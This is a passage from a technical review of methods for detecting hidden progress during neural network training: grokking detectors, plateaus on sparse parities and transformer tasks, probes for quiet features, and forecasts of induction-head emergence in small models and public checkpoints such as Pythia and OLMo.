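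On modular addition, the power law covered the whole spectrum rather than only its tail, which made the fits unreliable. During the collapse, α rose instead of falling, so someone monitoring α on a new task would not know whether to worry about a rise or a fall.

The second detector counts correlation traps. It shuffles all the entries of a weight matrix at random, computes the eigenvalues, and compares them with the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the bulk for independent entries. Any eigenvalue well above the law's upper edge is a trap. For the square noise matrix above, that edge is 4, the square of 2.

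Shuffling keeps the values of the weights but destroys their arrangement, so a feature that many neurons share through small weights disappears. Outliers remain only if the values themselves are unusual, for example if their mean is not zero or a few weights are very large. So although traps use only the weights, they are not designed to find a shared feature.

The fullest evidence comes from Prakash and Martin's later paper, *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026). It covers the digit task, modular addition, and a GPT-2-style transformer that must combine two invented facts to infer a third. In all three, the trap count stayed near zero while the network memorised and then generalised, and it rose when test accuracy began to decline. Traps therefore indicate the later collapse but do not predict generalisation. In the digit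 network, one large trap was present just before the collapse, but traps usually appeared as the decline began.

The controls here are more informative than Xu's. Adding weight decay reduced both the number of traps and the drop in test accuracy. Changing the overall scale of the weights did not produce traps in the earlier phases, so the number of traps doesn't just reflect the size of the weights.

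Some traps are harmless. To identify the harmful ones, Prakash and Martin propose removing each trap and measuring how much the network's outputs on random inputs change. They also found traps in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, but without checkpoints from training, they cannot match those traps to a decline in test performance.

### Does looking at activations give more warning?

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, argues that weight measures are too indirect and give little lead time. The alternative is the inter/intra-class distance ratio, or ILDR, computed from the activations just before the output layer:

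ILDR = (average squared distance between class centres) / (average squared distance of examples from their own class centre)

The ratio rises as the classes separate. It is computed on labelled held-out examples, so memorising the training set can't inflate it. The alarm triggers when the ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000.

On modular multiplication, the alarm came before test accuracy reached 95% with all eight random seeds, with a mean lead of 950 steps and a standard deviation of 250. An alarm based on the total weight norm came an average of 450 steps after accuracy reached 95%. Golwala's claim of little lead therefore holds for the weight norm on this task. The experiments don't test the claim for spectral measures, because Golwala recorded spectral entropy, which measures how evenly a matrix's singular values are spread, but never used it as an alarm.

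Golwala's own data also contradict the general claim that the weight norm lags, though only in a single run. In that run, a network learning to combine permutations of five objects grokked at step 20,200. The ILDR alarm came at step 5,400 and the weight-norm alarm at step 7,600, so the weight norm's lead was 12,600 steps, 85% of ILDR's. Golwala writes that the other signals came at around step 12,500, apparently confusing their lead times with their alarm times.

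Xu's results don't support a general ranking either. On SCAN, the peak in the query and key matrices preceded grokking by 40% to 63% of the steps to grokking, compared with 9% to 24% for ILDR on modular multiplication. These figures come from different tasks, and Xu identified the peaks after the runs, so they don't show that the weight measure is better.

ILDR should also be compared with test accuracy, since both require labelled held-out data. Golwala measured accuracy 200 steps after the alarm in five runs and found 7% in one, 32% to 37% in three, and 99% in the other. Chance is about 1% with 97 possible answers, so an alarm for accuracy above, say, 10% would probably have sounded at nearly the same time in most of these runs. ILDR may detect the middle of the transition more often than its beginning.

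With more training data, the lead disappeared. The alarm came at the same step as grokking when the training set held half of all possible examples, and 500 steps after grokking when it held 40%. These networks grokked at around step 3,000, and the alarm cannot sound before that step because its baseline is set then. The detection experiments included no negative runs, so ILDR has no measured false-alarm rate.

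### Which detectors have faced a parity?

These papers did not test any of the detectors proposed in 2026 on sparse parities or index models, although the true features of those targets are known and a detector's alarms could be checked against them.

| Quantity | What it requires | Tests on sparse parities or index models |
|---|---|---|
| WᵀW | Weights | Parities, at the end of training |
| AGOP | Weights and inputs | Parities, in a kernel method; multi-index targets, in older work to improve data efficiency |
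| Hessian eigenvectors | Weights and labelled data | Index models, to explain when learning is possible |
| Commutator defect | Weights and labelled data | None |
| Query and key matrices | Weights | None |
| Heavy-tail exponent | Weights | None |
| Correlation traps | Weights | None |
| ILDR | Weights and labelled held-out data | None |

Correlation traps might even give the wrong answer on a parity. After grokking a parity of 3 bits out of 40, the networks of Merrill and colleagues relied on only 6 or 8 of their 1,000 hidden neurons. Suppose 6 neurons each have three large weights and the other weights have decayed almost to zero. Shuffling would scatter these 18 large weights among 40,000 entries, mostly into separate rows and columns, where each could produce its own outlier. The detector could then report up to 18 traps in a network that generalises perfectly. Without shuffling, the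 diagonal of WᵀW would have three large entries, one for each relevant bit.

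## Do transformers make hidden progress on other algorithmic tasks?

Most of the parity experiments used small, fully connected networks. Language models are transformers, which process a sequence of tokens and use attention to determine how much information each position takes from the others. When small transformers learn tasks such as addition, their loss often stays nearly constant for a while and then drops. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) looks for hidden progress during these plateaus.

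### Attention improves before the loss falls

Gopalani and Hu's main task is a moving sum. The input is 16 random integers from 1 to 16. The first output is a copy of the first input, and each later output is the sum of two neighbouring inputs, modulo 17. They trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head on fresh examples at every step.

This task resembles a two-bit parity. A network that has found only one of the two inputs to a sum can rule out just one of the 17 possible answers. That reduces the lowest achievable loss on the output by about 2%, from 2.83 to 2.77. Finding the other input as well reduces it to zero.

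Gopalani and Hu measured the share of the network's attention that went to the correct input positions. Evenly spread attention would give about 8%. The share rose from near zero to about 80% over training, more gradually than the loss fell. It increased noticeably between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely changing. Measuring this share requires knowing which inputs matter, as does tracking the weights on the relevant bits of a parity.

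The outputs also changed during the plateau. Within about 50 steps, 80% of outputs were the same as the next one, compared with about 6% in the correct answers. The network's hidden states at different output positions became nearly parallel, with an average cosine of about 0.95. Both figures then declined as attention improved. An observer can compute them without knowing the task, which makes them more practical than the attention measure, but Gopalani and Hu did not test them as warning signs. They found similarly parallel hidden states very early in the training of language models. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the average cosine fell from 0.93 to 0.43 by step 600, so the drop could not be used to predict abilities that appear much later.

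On most of the seven tasks, the network learned an easy part first. When adding numbers of up to four digits, it first learned the leading digit of the answer, which is always 0 or 1. When rearranging a sequence, it at first produced the right tokens in the wrong order. As with Ma's transformers, scoring the outputs separately reveals this kind of progress. Copying and reversing a sequence had only very brief plateaus. Each output in these two tasks depends on a single input token, so the network doesn't need to find two inputs before the loss can fall.

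### Changing the attention changes the plateau

Gopalani and Hu then multiplied the attention on the correct positions by a constant during training. A factor of 10 from the first step made the network learn faster and lowered the peak cosine from 0.95 to about 0.6. Factors of 0.5 and 0.2 lengthened the plateau. In another experiment, they copied the embeddings and the query and key matrices from a fully trained network, froze them, and trained the other layers from scratch. This removed the plateau, but copying the trained feed-forward layers instead did not.

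These results show that slow attention learning prolongs the plateau, but they don't explain why the loss then falls so suddenly. *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (2024) makes the same distinction about an earlier claim that the softmax function lengthens plateaus.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tried a similar intervention on a task made of sparse parities. Their transformer reads 16 random bits and predicts 16 more, each the parity of three of the input bits. The loss on each output bit fell abruptly, at different times for different bits. In the case they examined most closely, two attention heads switched from attending almost uniformly to attending to the correct inputs between steps 2,500 and 3,000. The loss fell at the same time, so the switch would not have given advance warning. When the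 researchers added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct inputs, the network learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once.

The task was hardest when about half the input bits were relevant. This is consistent with a search over possible attention patterns, since there are 560 ways to choose 3 bits out of 16 and 12,870 ways to choose 8, but only one way to choose all 16. More attention heads consistently lowered the final loss. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches independently, but they did not test this. In the parity experiments of Barak and colleagues, however, extra neurons soon stopped speeding up learning. An MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention with learned mixing weights that are the same for every input, learned the same task about ten times faster than the transformer.

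Gopalani and Hu left open why attention is slow to learn. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, give a partial answer for a simpler task, recognising whether a string contains a particular unknown symbol. Their transformer outputs

f = Σᵢ γᵢβᵢ − 1

where γᵢ is the share of attention on symbol i and βᵢ is the output weight for that symbol. If αᵢ is the symbol's attention score, then

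∂f/∂αᵢ = γᵢ(βᵢ − Σⱼ γⱼβⱼ)

The gradient for the attention scores is zero when all the output weights are equal, because moving attention from one symbol to another then doesn't change the output. It becomes useful only once the output layer has begun to distinguish the symbols.

Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that the task can be learned with one step on the output layer, then one on the attention, then further training of the output layer. If the attention step comes first, starting from uniform attention, the method fails for at least one target symbol. Not every task requires this order, though. In their earlier work on parities, they trained the attention with the output layer fixed.

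### Quiet features

The attention measures show whether a network is using the right inputs. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for intermediate results that a network might compute from those inputs. They trained transformers on ten tasks: binary addition and multiplication, a two-level majority vote, five graph problems, and two problems about choosing the best part of a list.

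Much of their evidence concerns a plateau over compute rather than over the steps of one run. They set a series of compute budgets, trained many networks at each, and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. This took 18,544 runs. On six of the ten tasks, the best loss improved little over a wide range of budgets and then fell quickly. (On multiplication and breadth-first search, it declined gradually before the faster fall.)

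Each point on such a curve is a separate network that has finished training. If a network on the plateau contains a useful feature, a larger budget might succeed, but that run ended without solving the task, so an alarm based on the feature would have been false. Naidu and colleagues also found early features within single runs, but they plotted runs from the smallest budget that reached 100% accuracy, so those runs can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate.

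To find the features, they used linear probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions that predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations. They trained a probe for every layer and token position on 10,000 examples, and used probes on untrained networks as a baseline. For the addition task, they looked for the carry. For breadth-first search, which explores a graph level by level, they looked for the queue of vertices waiting to be explored. They call a feature quiet if the probes detect it before the loss drops sharply, and loud if it appears during or after the drop.

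Naidu and colleagues suggest that quiet features don't lower the loss because the tasks are all-or-nothing. This holds for the carry in binary addition. Each bit of the sum, except the last, is the parity of the two input bits in its column and the carry from the previous column. The carry alone is uncorrelated with that parity, so a network that has only the carry predicts the bit no better than chance.

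However, detecting the carry with a probe doesn't establish that the network has computed it. Let x and y be a column's two input bits and z its sum bit, all written as 0 or 1. The carry out of the column is 1 exactly when x + y − z is at least 1. A linear probe at the position of z can therefore recover the carry as soon as attention has copied x and y there. The quiet feature could just be another sign that the network has found the right inputs.

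To test whether the features were needed, Naidu and colleagues removed each binary feature's direction from the activations, so that the probe could no longer tell whether the feature was present. They compared the resulting accuracy with the accuracy after removing a random direction. For addition, the differences in percentage points were:

| Feature removed | 16-bit numbers | 32-bit numbers | 64-bit numbers |
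|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | −41 | −50 | −75 |
| Next bit of the first number | 0 | −93 | −6 |

Removing the queue in breadth-first search reduced performance by 44 points, and removing the carry in multiplication reduced it by 20. The carry results are consistent across sizes, but the results for the next bit are erratic. That bit is also part of the input, so a network may be able to obtain it in another way.

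In the extended version of the paper, Naidu and colleagues report that these networks reached 100% accuracy on addition and 77% on multiplication without any ablation, so they had already learned most or all of their task. The ablations are good evidence that finished networks use some of these directions, but they don't show that the features present during the plateau caused the later success. For many quiet features, the probe's loss rose again at larger budgets, which may mean that the networks switched to a different representation. A more direct test would suppress the feature during the plateau and check whether this delays the fall in loss, much as Gopalani and Hu did with attention.

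The probes also require more prior knowledge than most of the parity measures. The hidden features of a parity are the inputs that determine it, and researchers can detect progress from the largest weight movement without knowing which inputs those are. To probe for a carry or a queue, they must guess which algorithm the network will learn and label examples with that algorithm's intermediate results. If the network learns a different algorithm, the probe may find nothing even though learning is well under way.

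### MLPs and transformers on noisy parities

Paren trained fully connected networks (MLPs) and transformers on non-sparse parities. With 8,000 training examples and 10,000 steps, both reliably learned parities on up to 16 bits. With ten times as many examples, the MLPs reached 22 bits, while the transformers could not fit even their training data at 18 bits. When every batch was freshly sampled, the transformers failed above 10 bits.

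More training steps helped but didn't remove the problem. At 22 bits, transformers trained on 240,000 examples reached 77% training accuracy, while those trained on 24,000 examples for a tenth as many steps reached 90%.

Paren also added noise, so that the parity disagreed with the label in up to 40% of examples. The transformers were less sensitive to this noise than the MLPs, which often memorised the noisy examples, but more sensitive to the number of bits. These differences are hard to attribute to attention alone, because at the same width setting the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters, a different learning rate and more regularisation.

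The MLPs nevertheless used parameters and compute more efficiently. This is surprising because Paren cites a 2025 proof by Han and Ghoshdastidar that a single attention head can efficiently find the relevant bits of a parity when an MLP with as many parameters cannot. However, the proof concerns large problems, and Paren's were small.

Paren hypothesizes that attention can find the relevant bits quickly only if the gradient signal is strong enough relative to the noise, and that more varied data lowers this ratio. Paren proposes testing this by measuring the Fourier gap, but did not do so.

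At the starting weights, the true gap doesn't depend on the size of the training set, and a batch of 256 is equally noisy whether or not its examples will be reused. Any advantage of a small data set would have to come from sampling errors that recur on every pass, or from changes later in training. An experiment should therefore measure the gap on both the training sample and fresh data, at several points in the run.

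### The same mechanism or the same curve?

According to Barak and colleagues, the loss on parity plateaus because it cannot fall until several weights are in place and because the average gradient that moves those weights is weak.

Some of the transformer tasks provide good evidence for the first cause. In the moving sum, binary addition and the linked parities of Baherwani and colleagues, having one correct input helps little or not at all without the others. The attention interventions confirm that finding the inputs is the slow part of learning the moving sum and the linked parities.

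The second cause remains untested in these tasks. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* lists proofs of hidden progress, some of them for networks that learn to imitate another network, but none covers the transformer experiments. Gopalani and Hu's attention measure rises gradually, as one would expect if a weak signal were accumulating, but they did not measure the signal itself. Attention can also develop late because it lacks a useful gradient at first. In Han and Ghoshdastidar's task, it gets none until the output layer has begun to learn, whereas the gradient on a parity can favour the relevant bits from the first step.

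The linked parities would be a good place to look for the missing evidence, because every output bit has a known support. Baherwani and colleagues found that networks with different random seeds learned the output bits in different orders. If the parity mechanism is at work, the bits with the largest initial gradient gaps should tend to be learned first, and runs with the same starting weights but different batches should learn the bits in much the same order.

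## Do progress measures forecast capability jumps in language models?

Baherwani and colleagues built their linked parities to imitate behavior they had seen in language models. They studied Pythia, a family of openly released models with many saved checkpoints, using five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters and ten random seeds per size. In one test, the models had to complete a second repetition of the digits 1 to 9. Every run at the two largest sizes learned to do this. At smaller sizes, the point at which models learned it varied widely between seeds, and some runs never learned it.

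In the plotted runs, the probability of the correct digit jumped from one checkpoint to the next, and several attention heads changed at the same time. Copying the attention patterns of the 16 most influential heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one recovered most of the improvement, which is good evidence that slow attention learning had been limiting the model's performance. But the patterns and the ability appeared between the same two checkpoints, typically 1,000 steps apart, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the jump.

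### What a forecast has to supply

A forecaster must define the event in absolute terms before the run starts. Howe at first dated an ability to the step at which a run reached half its maximum score, but a late outlier distorted the maximum in one Pythia model, so Howe switched to fixed thresholds. A fraction of the maximum also can't be used to track a run in progress, because nobody knows the maximum until the run ends.

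The alarm threshold must be chosen on different runs from those used to test it. Howe chooses thresholds on one set of runs, allowing false alarms on at most 5% of the negative runs in that set, and scores them on another. Howe requires at least five negative runs in each set, a minimum adopted after a rule fitted with only one negative run turned out to be useless.

An alarm in a negative run hardly counts against the detector if the run would have succeeded with more training, because the alarm was warranted. It is much stronger evidence against the detector if the run has settled on the wrong structure or the experimenter has made the ability impossible.

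Finally, a forecast based on a progress measure has to be better than forecasts that take less work. Every developer already records the loss, and some jumps can be predicted from the training settings before training starts.

### Jumps that come from the metric

The event is hard to define because the choice of score can create the jump. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made this objection in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* to reports that abilities appear suddenly in larger models. An answer of L tokens counts as correct only if every token is correct, as with the block accuracy of Ma's transformers. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, its accuracy is about pᴸ. With L = 5, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises the accuracy from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the expected number of wrong tokens falls in equal steps,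 from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. The jumps disappeared when the researchers counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers. With more test questions, small models that had seemed unable to do the task scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics: exact match with the target, and whether the correct option had the highest probability.

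They compare finished models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to checkpoints from one training run. If the objection is right about an ability, that ability is easier to forecast, because an observer can track the smooth score instead. The objection doesn't explain the plateau on a sparse parity, where the loss is also flat.

Later studies have mostly responded by using continuous scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored intermediate checkpoints on two sets of exam questions, using the probability of the correct choice and the squared error of the probabilities. Both scores still improved only after the pre-training loss fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous statistics at once, including word length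 and vocabulary.

A continuous score can still exaggerate a jump. If the loss on a token falls from 6 nats to 0, one nat at a time, the token's probability goes from 0.2% to 0.7%, 2%, 5%, 14%, 37% and 100%. Most of the rise comes at the end, even though the loss fell at a constant rate. This caution also applies to the probabilities that Baherwani and colleagues plotted. Zhao recommends checking a claimed jump with other metrics, other parts of the data and other prompts, and looking at the mechanism.

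### An ability with a known circuit

The best-studied jump is induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. After "A B C A B", a model with this ability predicts C. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), induction appeared between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens in the models where researchers first described it, along with a small bump in the training loss.

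Induction depends on two attention heads in different layers. As *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) explains, a head in the first layer copies the previous token into each position. A head in the second layer then looks for a position whose stored previous token matches the current token, and copies that position's own token. The second head has nothing to match until the first one works, so the first, called the previous-token head, is a natural candidate for an early warning of induction.

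But the training settings alone already predict much of the timing. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size B and the context length C and fitted the number of updates before induction heads begin to form:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

With a context of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates for a batch of 16 sequences and about 780 for a batch of 512. The larger batch needs fewer updates but more text, 407 million tokens instead of 46 million. Across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, and model size made no significant difference. The wide range of settings makes a high correlation easier to reach. Still, repeating six of the settings with two more seeds gave similar times, which leaves little variation for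 an internal measure to explain.

### Thirty runs with the same settings

The equation gives the same answer for every run with the same settings, so Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seed. The training data was an artificial language in which each token depends on the one before and some stretches repeat. Howe measured each network's copy advantage, which is how much better it predicts the repeated part of a sequence, and defined the jump as a copy advantage of at least 2 nats (about 7.4 times the probability) at two consecutive evaluations.

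The alarm sounded when a first-layer head's previous-token score reached 0.10. It came before the event in all 30 runs, by 825 to 1,125 steps (median 975). The rank correlation between alarm and event times was 0.977.

An alarm set at the best training-loss threshold ranked the runs equally well, also with a rank correlation of 0.977. But its median lead was 50 steps, and at worst it came 25 steps late, so it detects a jump already under way rather than forecasting one. Howe gives results for only this loss threshold, so they don't show how well a higher threshold, which would trigger the alarm earlier, would rank the runs.

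Howe's forecast can also be compared with a constant one. The events fell between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so someone who had seen such runs before could predict that 1,750-step range before training started. Howe's forecast, which uses an internal measure, comes only about 975 steps before the event but is much narrower. Calibrated on 15 runs, its intervals had a median width of 300 steps and contained the event in all 15 remaining runs.

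To count false alarms, Howe trained 15 more networks that could not learn induction. Ten were trained on the same language without repetitions, and five had only one layer. None of the 15 triggered an alarm.

### A language in which the alarm fails

Networks trained without repetitions may have passed this test because a previous-token head would not have helped them predict the next token. When each token depends only on the one before, looking further back is useful only for spotting repetitions. Howe then built a language in which the next token also depends partly on the token before the current one. In this language, a previous-token head helps with ordinary prediction, whether or not the network can learn induction.

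In this trap language, the alarm went off falsely in all 10 blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400. Howe had predicted this and had already specified a second rule, which also requires the copy advantage to have begun rising at the same evaluation. The combined rule raised no false alarms in the blocked runs. In the 10 runs that learned induction, its alarms came in exactly the same order as the events, a median of 1,900 steps ahead.

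This is an impressive repair, but the combined rule probably works differently in the two languages. In the first, the early rise in copying was uncorrelated with the timing of the event (rank correlation −0.03), so the information about timing must have come from the attention head. In the trap language, the head forms early for other reasons, so the copying signal presumably determines when the alarm goes off. Someone applying the rule to a third language wouldn't know in advance which part to rely on.

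The combined rule raised no false alarms on the study's 33 blocked runs, which Howe calls certified. With 33 runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate is 8.7%, above Howe's limit of 5%. Like Xu's controls, the blocked runs differ from the successful ones by design, here in their data or architecture.

### Blind tests and a wider interval

Howe next kept the original rule unchanged, including the interval of 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and applied it once to new settings. The event fell within this interval in all 10 runs with a wider network and fewer repetitions, and in 9 of 10 runs with a new language of the first type. Six new blocked runs produced no false alarms.

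The rule then failed when Howe changed the speed of training. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and event 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. The ratio of the alarm step to the event step stayed roughly constant over 80 runs, with a median of 84%. A new rule predicted the event at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step, and passed a blind test on five runs with another learning rate.

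However, the new interval is much wider. For an alarm at step 5,400, it runs from about 6,000 to 7,340, or 1,350 steps, while all 30 events in the first experiment fell within a span of 1,750 steps. At fixed settings, the new rule is therefore hardly more precise than a constant prediction. Its advantage over the equation from Aoyama and colleagues, which omits learning rate, is that it adjusts when the learning rate changes.

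A constant ratio may also be weak evidence about induction. If a lower learning rate slows all of training equally, every milestone still occurs at the same fraction of the run. In the single-index example with information exponent 3, the overlap reaches 0.1 once 90% of the time has passed, at any training speed. Howe considers the ratio unexplained and suggests that competition between things to learn might determine it.

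The evidence comes from a preprint by one independent researcher, Howe, who recorded the predictions publicly before the runs, but in a personal code repository rather than with a third party. The forecasts cover one ability in two-layer networks, and the only change in network size in the blind tests was an increase in width from 256 to 320.

According to Howe, a developer of the largest models has a single run, no blocked copies of it, and no known precursor for most of the abilities that cause concern. The developer could in principle create blocked runs at any scale by removing the training data an ability needs, but would probably do this with smaller models and then have to show that the calibration carries over.

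### Public checkpoints

Larger models give some evidence that the previous-token score rises before the copy advantage. Howe examined five Pythia models with 70 million to 410 million parameters. At 1.07 billion tokens, the previous-token score was already 0.37, while the copy advantage was only 0.022 nats. One checkpoint later, at 2.1 billion tokens, the copy advantage was 9.7 nats. Nats are the units of the loss, so the jump doesn't come from a nonlinear metric.

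Two generations of OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, showed the same order:

| Model | Tokens | Previous-token score | Copy advantage | Next checkpoint with induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 8 billion | 0.43 | 0.71 nats | 12 billion tokens |
| OLMo 2 | 1 billion | 0.22 | −0.14 nats | 21 billion tokens |

These checkpoints confirm that the head can form first, but they provide little information about the lead time. In OLMo 2, induction could have appeared anywhere within a span of 20 billion tokens. In Pythia, it appeared at the same checkpoint in all five models, as one would expect if the training settings determine the timing.

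*PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to bring five Pythia sizes up to ten seeds each. Howe overlooks these runs in arguing that public models can't test forecasts for individual seeds because there is only one run per configuration. The runs are of limited use for studying induction, because Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, when the change happens, but they could be valuable for studying abilities that appear later. The small models that never learned the repetition task would be useful as negative runs, because they have the same data and architecture as the successes.

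Variation between seeds also complicates forecasts from one model size to another. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many networks on addition and tested them on longer numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. With one run per size, the curve of performance against size can look smooth or show a jump, depending on which group each run falls into. A forecast for a larger model would then have to be a probability of success.

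### Detectors that failed on grokking

Before turning to language models, Howe tested forecasts on 466 grokking runs. On images of handwritten digits, a forecaster that combined several signals had a median lead of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay. It was tuned on ordinary runs, and its lead fell sharply on runs where Howe had controlled the size of the weights. The median lead from the weight norm alone fell to zero. The intervention disturbed the same features that had kept false alarms down.

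On modular arithmetic, no forecaster met the 5% limit on false alarms, and blocked runs showed more apparent progress than successful runs did before they succeeded.

The result most relevant to spectral detectors concerns a probe that needed no labels. It gave a lead of 34,200 steps in validation, but in a confirmation test that Howe specified in advance, it raised false alarms on new blocked runs. It turned out to respond mainly to whether Howe had intervened in the run. Several spectral measures proposed for grokking have passed only the kind of validation test that this probe passed.

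### A collapse that every task shares

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, proposes a measure that doesn't depend on knowing the circuit. It is the effective number of dimensions in a network's hidden states, called RankMe. Take the hidden states for 200 examples of a task, compute the singular values, and divide each by their sum to get shares qᵢ. Then

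RankMe = exp(−Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ)

Two equal singular values give 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4.

Billa trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. For every task and size, RankMe dropped sharply within the first 200 to 1,000 steps and then recovered. Billa counted an ability as acquired once accuracy stayed at 50% or more for three consecutive checkpoints. On the hard tasks (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication), RankMe reached its low point before the models acquired the ability, and Billa calls it a reliable precursor for those tasks. On easy tasks, the models learned during the drop, so there was no warning.

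The claim of a 100% success rate at all six sizes rests on the middle level of difficulty. At that level, no network acquired a hard task before step 2,600. As with Xu's detector, an alarm fixed at step 1,000 would therefore have done at least as well. (Another table in the paper gives RankMe a rate of 89% at two sizes, probably because it includes easier levels, which some networks learned within 1,000 steps.)

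A collapse that occurs on every task can't forecast learning on a particular one unless its timing or depth varies with what happens later. Billa tested whether early RankMe values predict the order in which networks learn tasks. The values separated hard tasks from easy ones but predicted the order within each group no better than chance. The smallest network never learned the hardest multiplication problems. If its hidden states collapsed on those problems as they did on the other tasks, the collapse was a false alarm, but Billa left this case out of the success rate.

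The results on Pythia have the same problem. Billa screened seven more benchmarks for an ability that appears late in the 2.8-billion-parameter model's training and chose a test of logical deduction. RankMe was lowest at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000. Accuracy was zero until step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000, the end of training. The reported gap of about 49,000 steps seems to run from the recovery to the checkpoint with 24% accuracy. By the 50% criterion, the gap would be about 142,000 steps.

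The 410-million-parameter model went through nearly the same collapse, with a low point of 6.8 instead of 7.8. Its accuracy on the same test peaked at 28% and then fell to 4%. Billa takes the similarity as a sign that small models can stand in for large ones. But the similarity is a weakness for forecasting, because the measure looks alike in a model that reaches 50% accuracy and in one that ends near zero.

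### Was the parity task easy?

One of Billa's easy tasks is to compute the parity of a string of 4, 6 or 8 bits. Every bit affects the answer, so this is not sparse parity. A network could also memorise the inputs, since each level has at most 256.

The 50% criterion is also unsuitable for this task, because guessing between ODD and EVEN is right half the time. A fair coin takes 14 tosses on average to land heads three times in a row. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, a network that had learned only to answer ODD or EVEN would be expected to start its run of three successes after about 1,200 steps. The 18 acquisition times that Billa gives for parity average 1,450 steps, so they are not evidence that the networks had learned parity by then or that the task was easy.

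Guessing also explains much of the apparent hidden learning. Billa trained linear probes on hidden states from just before acquisition to predict the correct answer one letter at a time. The first letter of ODD or EVEN determines the rest, so a probe that guessed the first letter and got the others right would score about 86%. The probes scored 87% to 94%. As with the quiet features in algorithmic tasks, a successful probe doesn't establish that the network has worked out the answer.

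In all eight tasks, the log-probability of the correct answer reached the midpoint of its total rise 3 to 15 times sooner than accuracy reached 50%. At that midpoint, accuracy was typically still between 0 and 15%. Nobody can locate the midpoint during training, but a fixed log-probability threshold uses only the model's ordinary outputs and takes little compute, so it would be a useful baseline for any internal measure. Billa's runs would be suitable for testing it.

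### How flat the loss surface is

The local learning coefficient, or LLC, is also meant to work without knowledge of the task. It describes how quickly the region of good weights around a solution shrinks as the permitted loss gets smaller. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ

up to logarithmic factors, and λ is the LLC. For a single weight with loss w², the permitted range is 2√ε wide, so λ = ½. For the flatter loss w⁴ it is 2ε^(1/4) wide, so λ = ¼. A low value means that many small changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged. In a real network, researchers estimate it by sampling weights near the current ones and measuring how much the loss rises.

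Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC throughout the training of a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters. They divided training at the points where the LLC curve levelled off, then looked for changes in the model within each stage. Four of the five stages had a clear match:

| Steps | Change in the model |
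|---|---|
| 0–900 | Learns which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | Learns common short phrases |
| 6,500–8,500 | Forms previous-token heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads |

Other seeds gave similar divisions. The LLC fell while the previous-token heads were forming, so in principle the start of that fall could have been used to predict induction. Hoogland and colleagues did not test this. They found the boundaries by smoothing the recorded curve and searching it for flat points, which is easier than recognising a flat point during training.

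They also found that the heads that later made up the circuit began to write to and read from a shared part of the hidden state before the outputs or attention patterns measurably changed. However, they knew which heads to look at because the circuit had formed by the end of training. Merrill and colleagues had the same advantage with the neurons of their sparse subnetworks.

Billa estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) in the smallest of the algorithmic networks and found no distinct event before the network acquired the capability. Billa writes in the text that the LLC peaked around step 400 and then declined, but in a figure caption that it rose together with accuracy on modular arithmetic; neither pattern gave advance warning. Billa also cites 2026 work on grokking in which the LLC followed transitions instead of predicting them.

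### Breakthroughs inside a smooth loss

A smooth total loss can be the sum of many abrupt transitions, as in multitask parity. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such transitions without dividing the data into tasks beforehand. Their method, POLCA, splits the change in loss on each token according to the direction in which the weights moved. For a direction b, the contribution of one training interval is approximately

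(slope of the token's loss along b) × (movement along b) + a correction for curvature

The method uses the directions in which the loss has the greatest curvature at successive checkpoints. It adds up the contributions to get one curve for each token and direction, then groups tokens with similar curves.

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried this on a 9-million-parameter transformer that adds three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated them by digit position but not by whether they involved carrying a 1. At most 51% of the tokens in any of these groups involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best POLCA group. After step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off, about 36% of the POLCA groups changed abruptly, but none of the ordinary-loss groups did.

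In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the groups often matched grammatical patterns. One group contained places where the model had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

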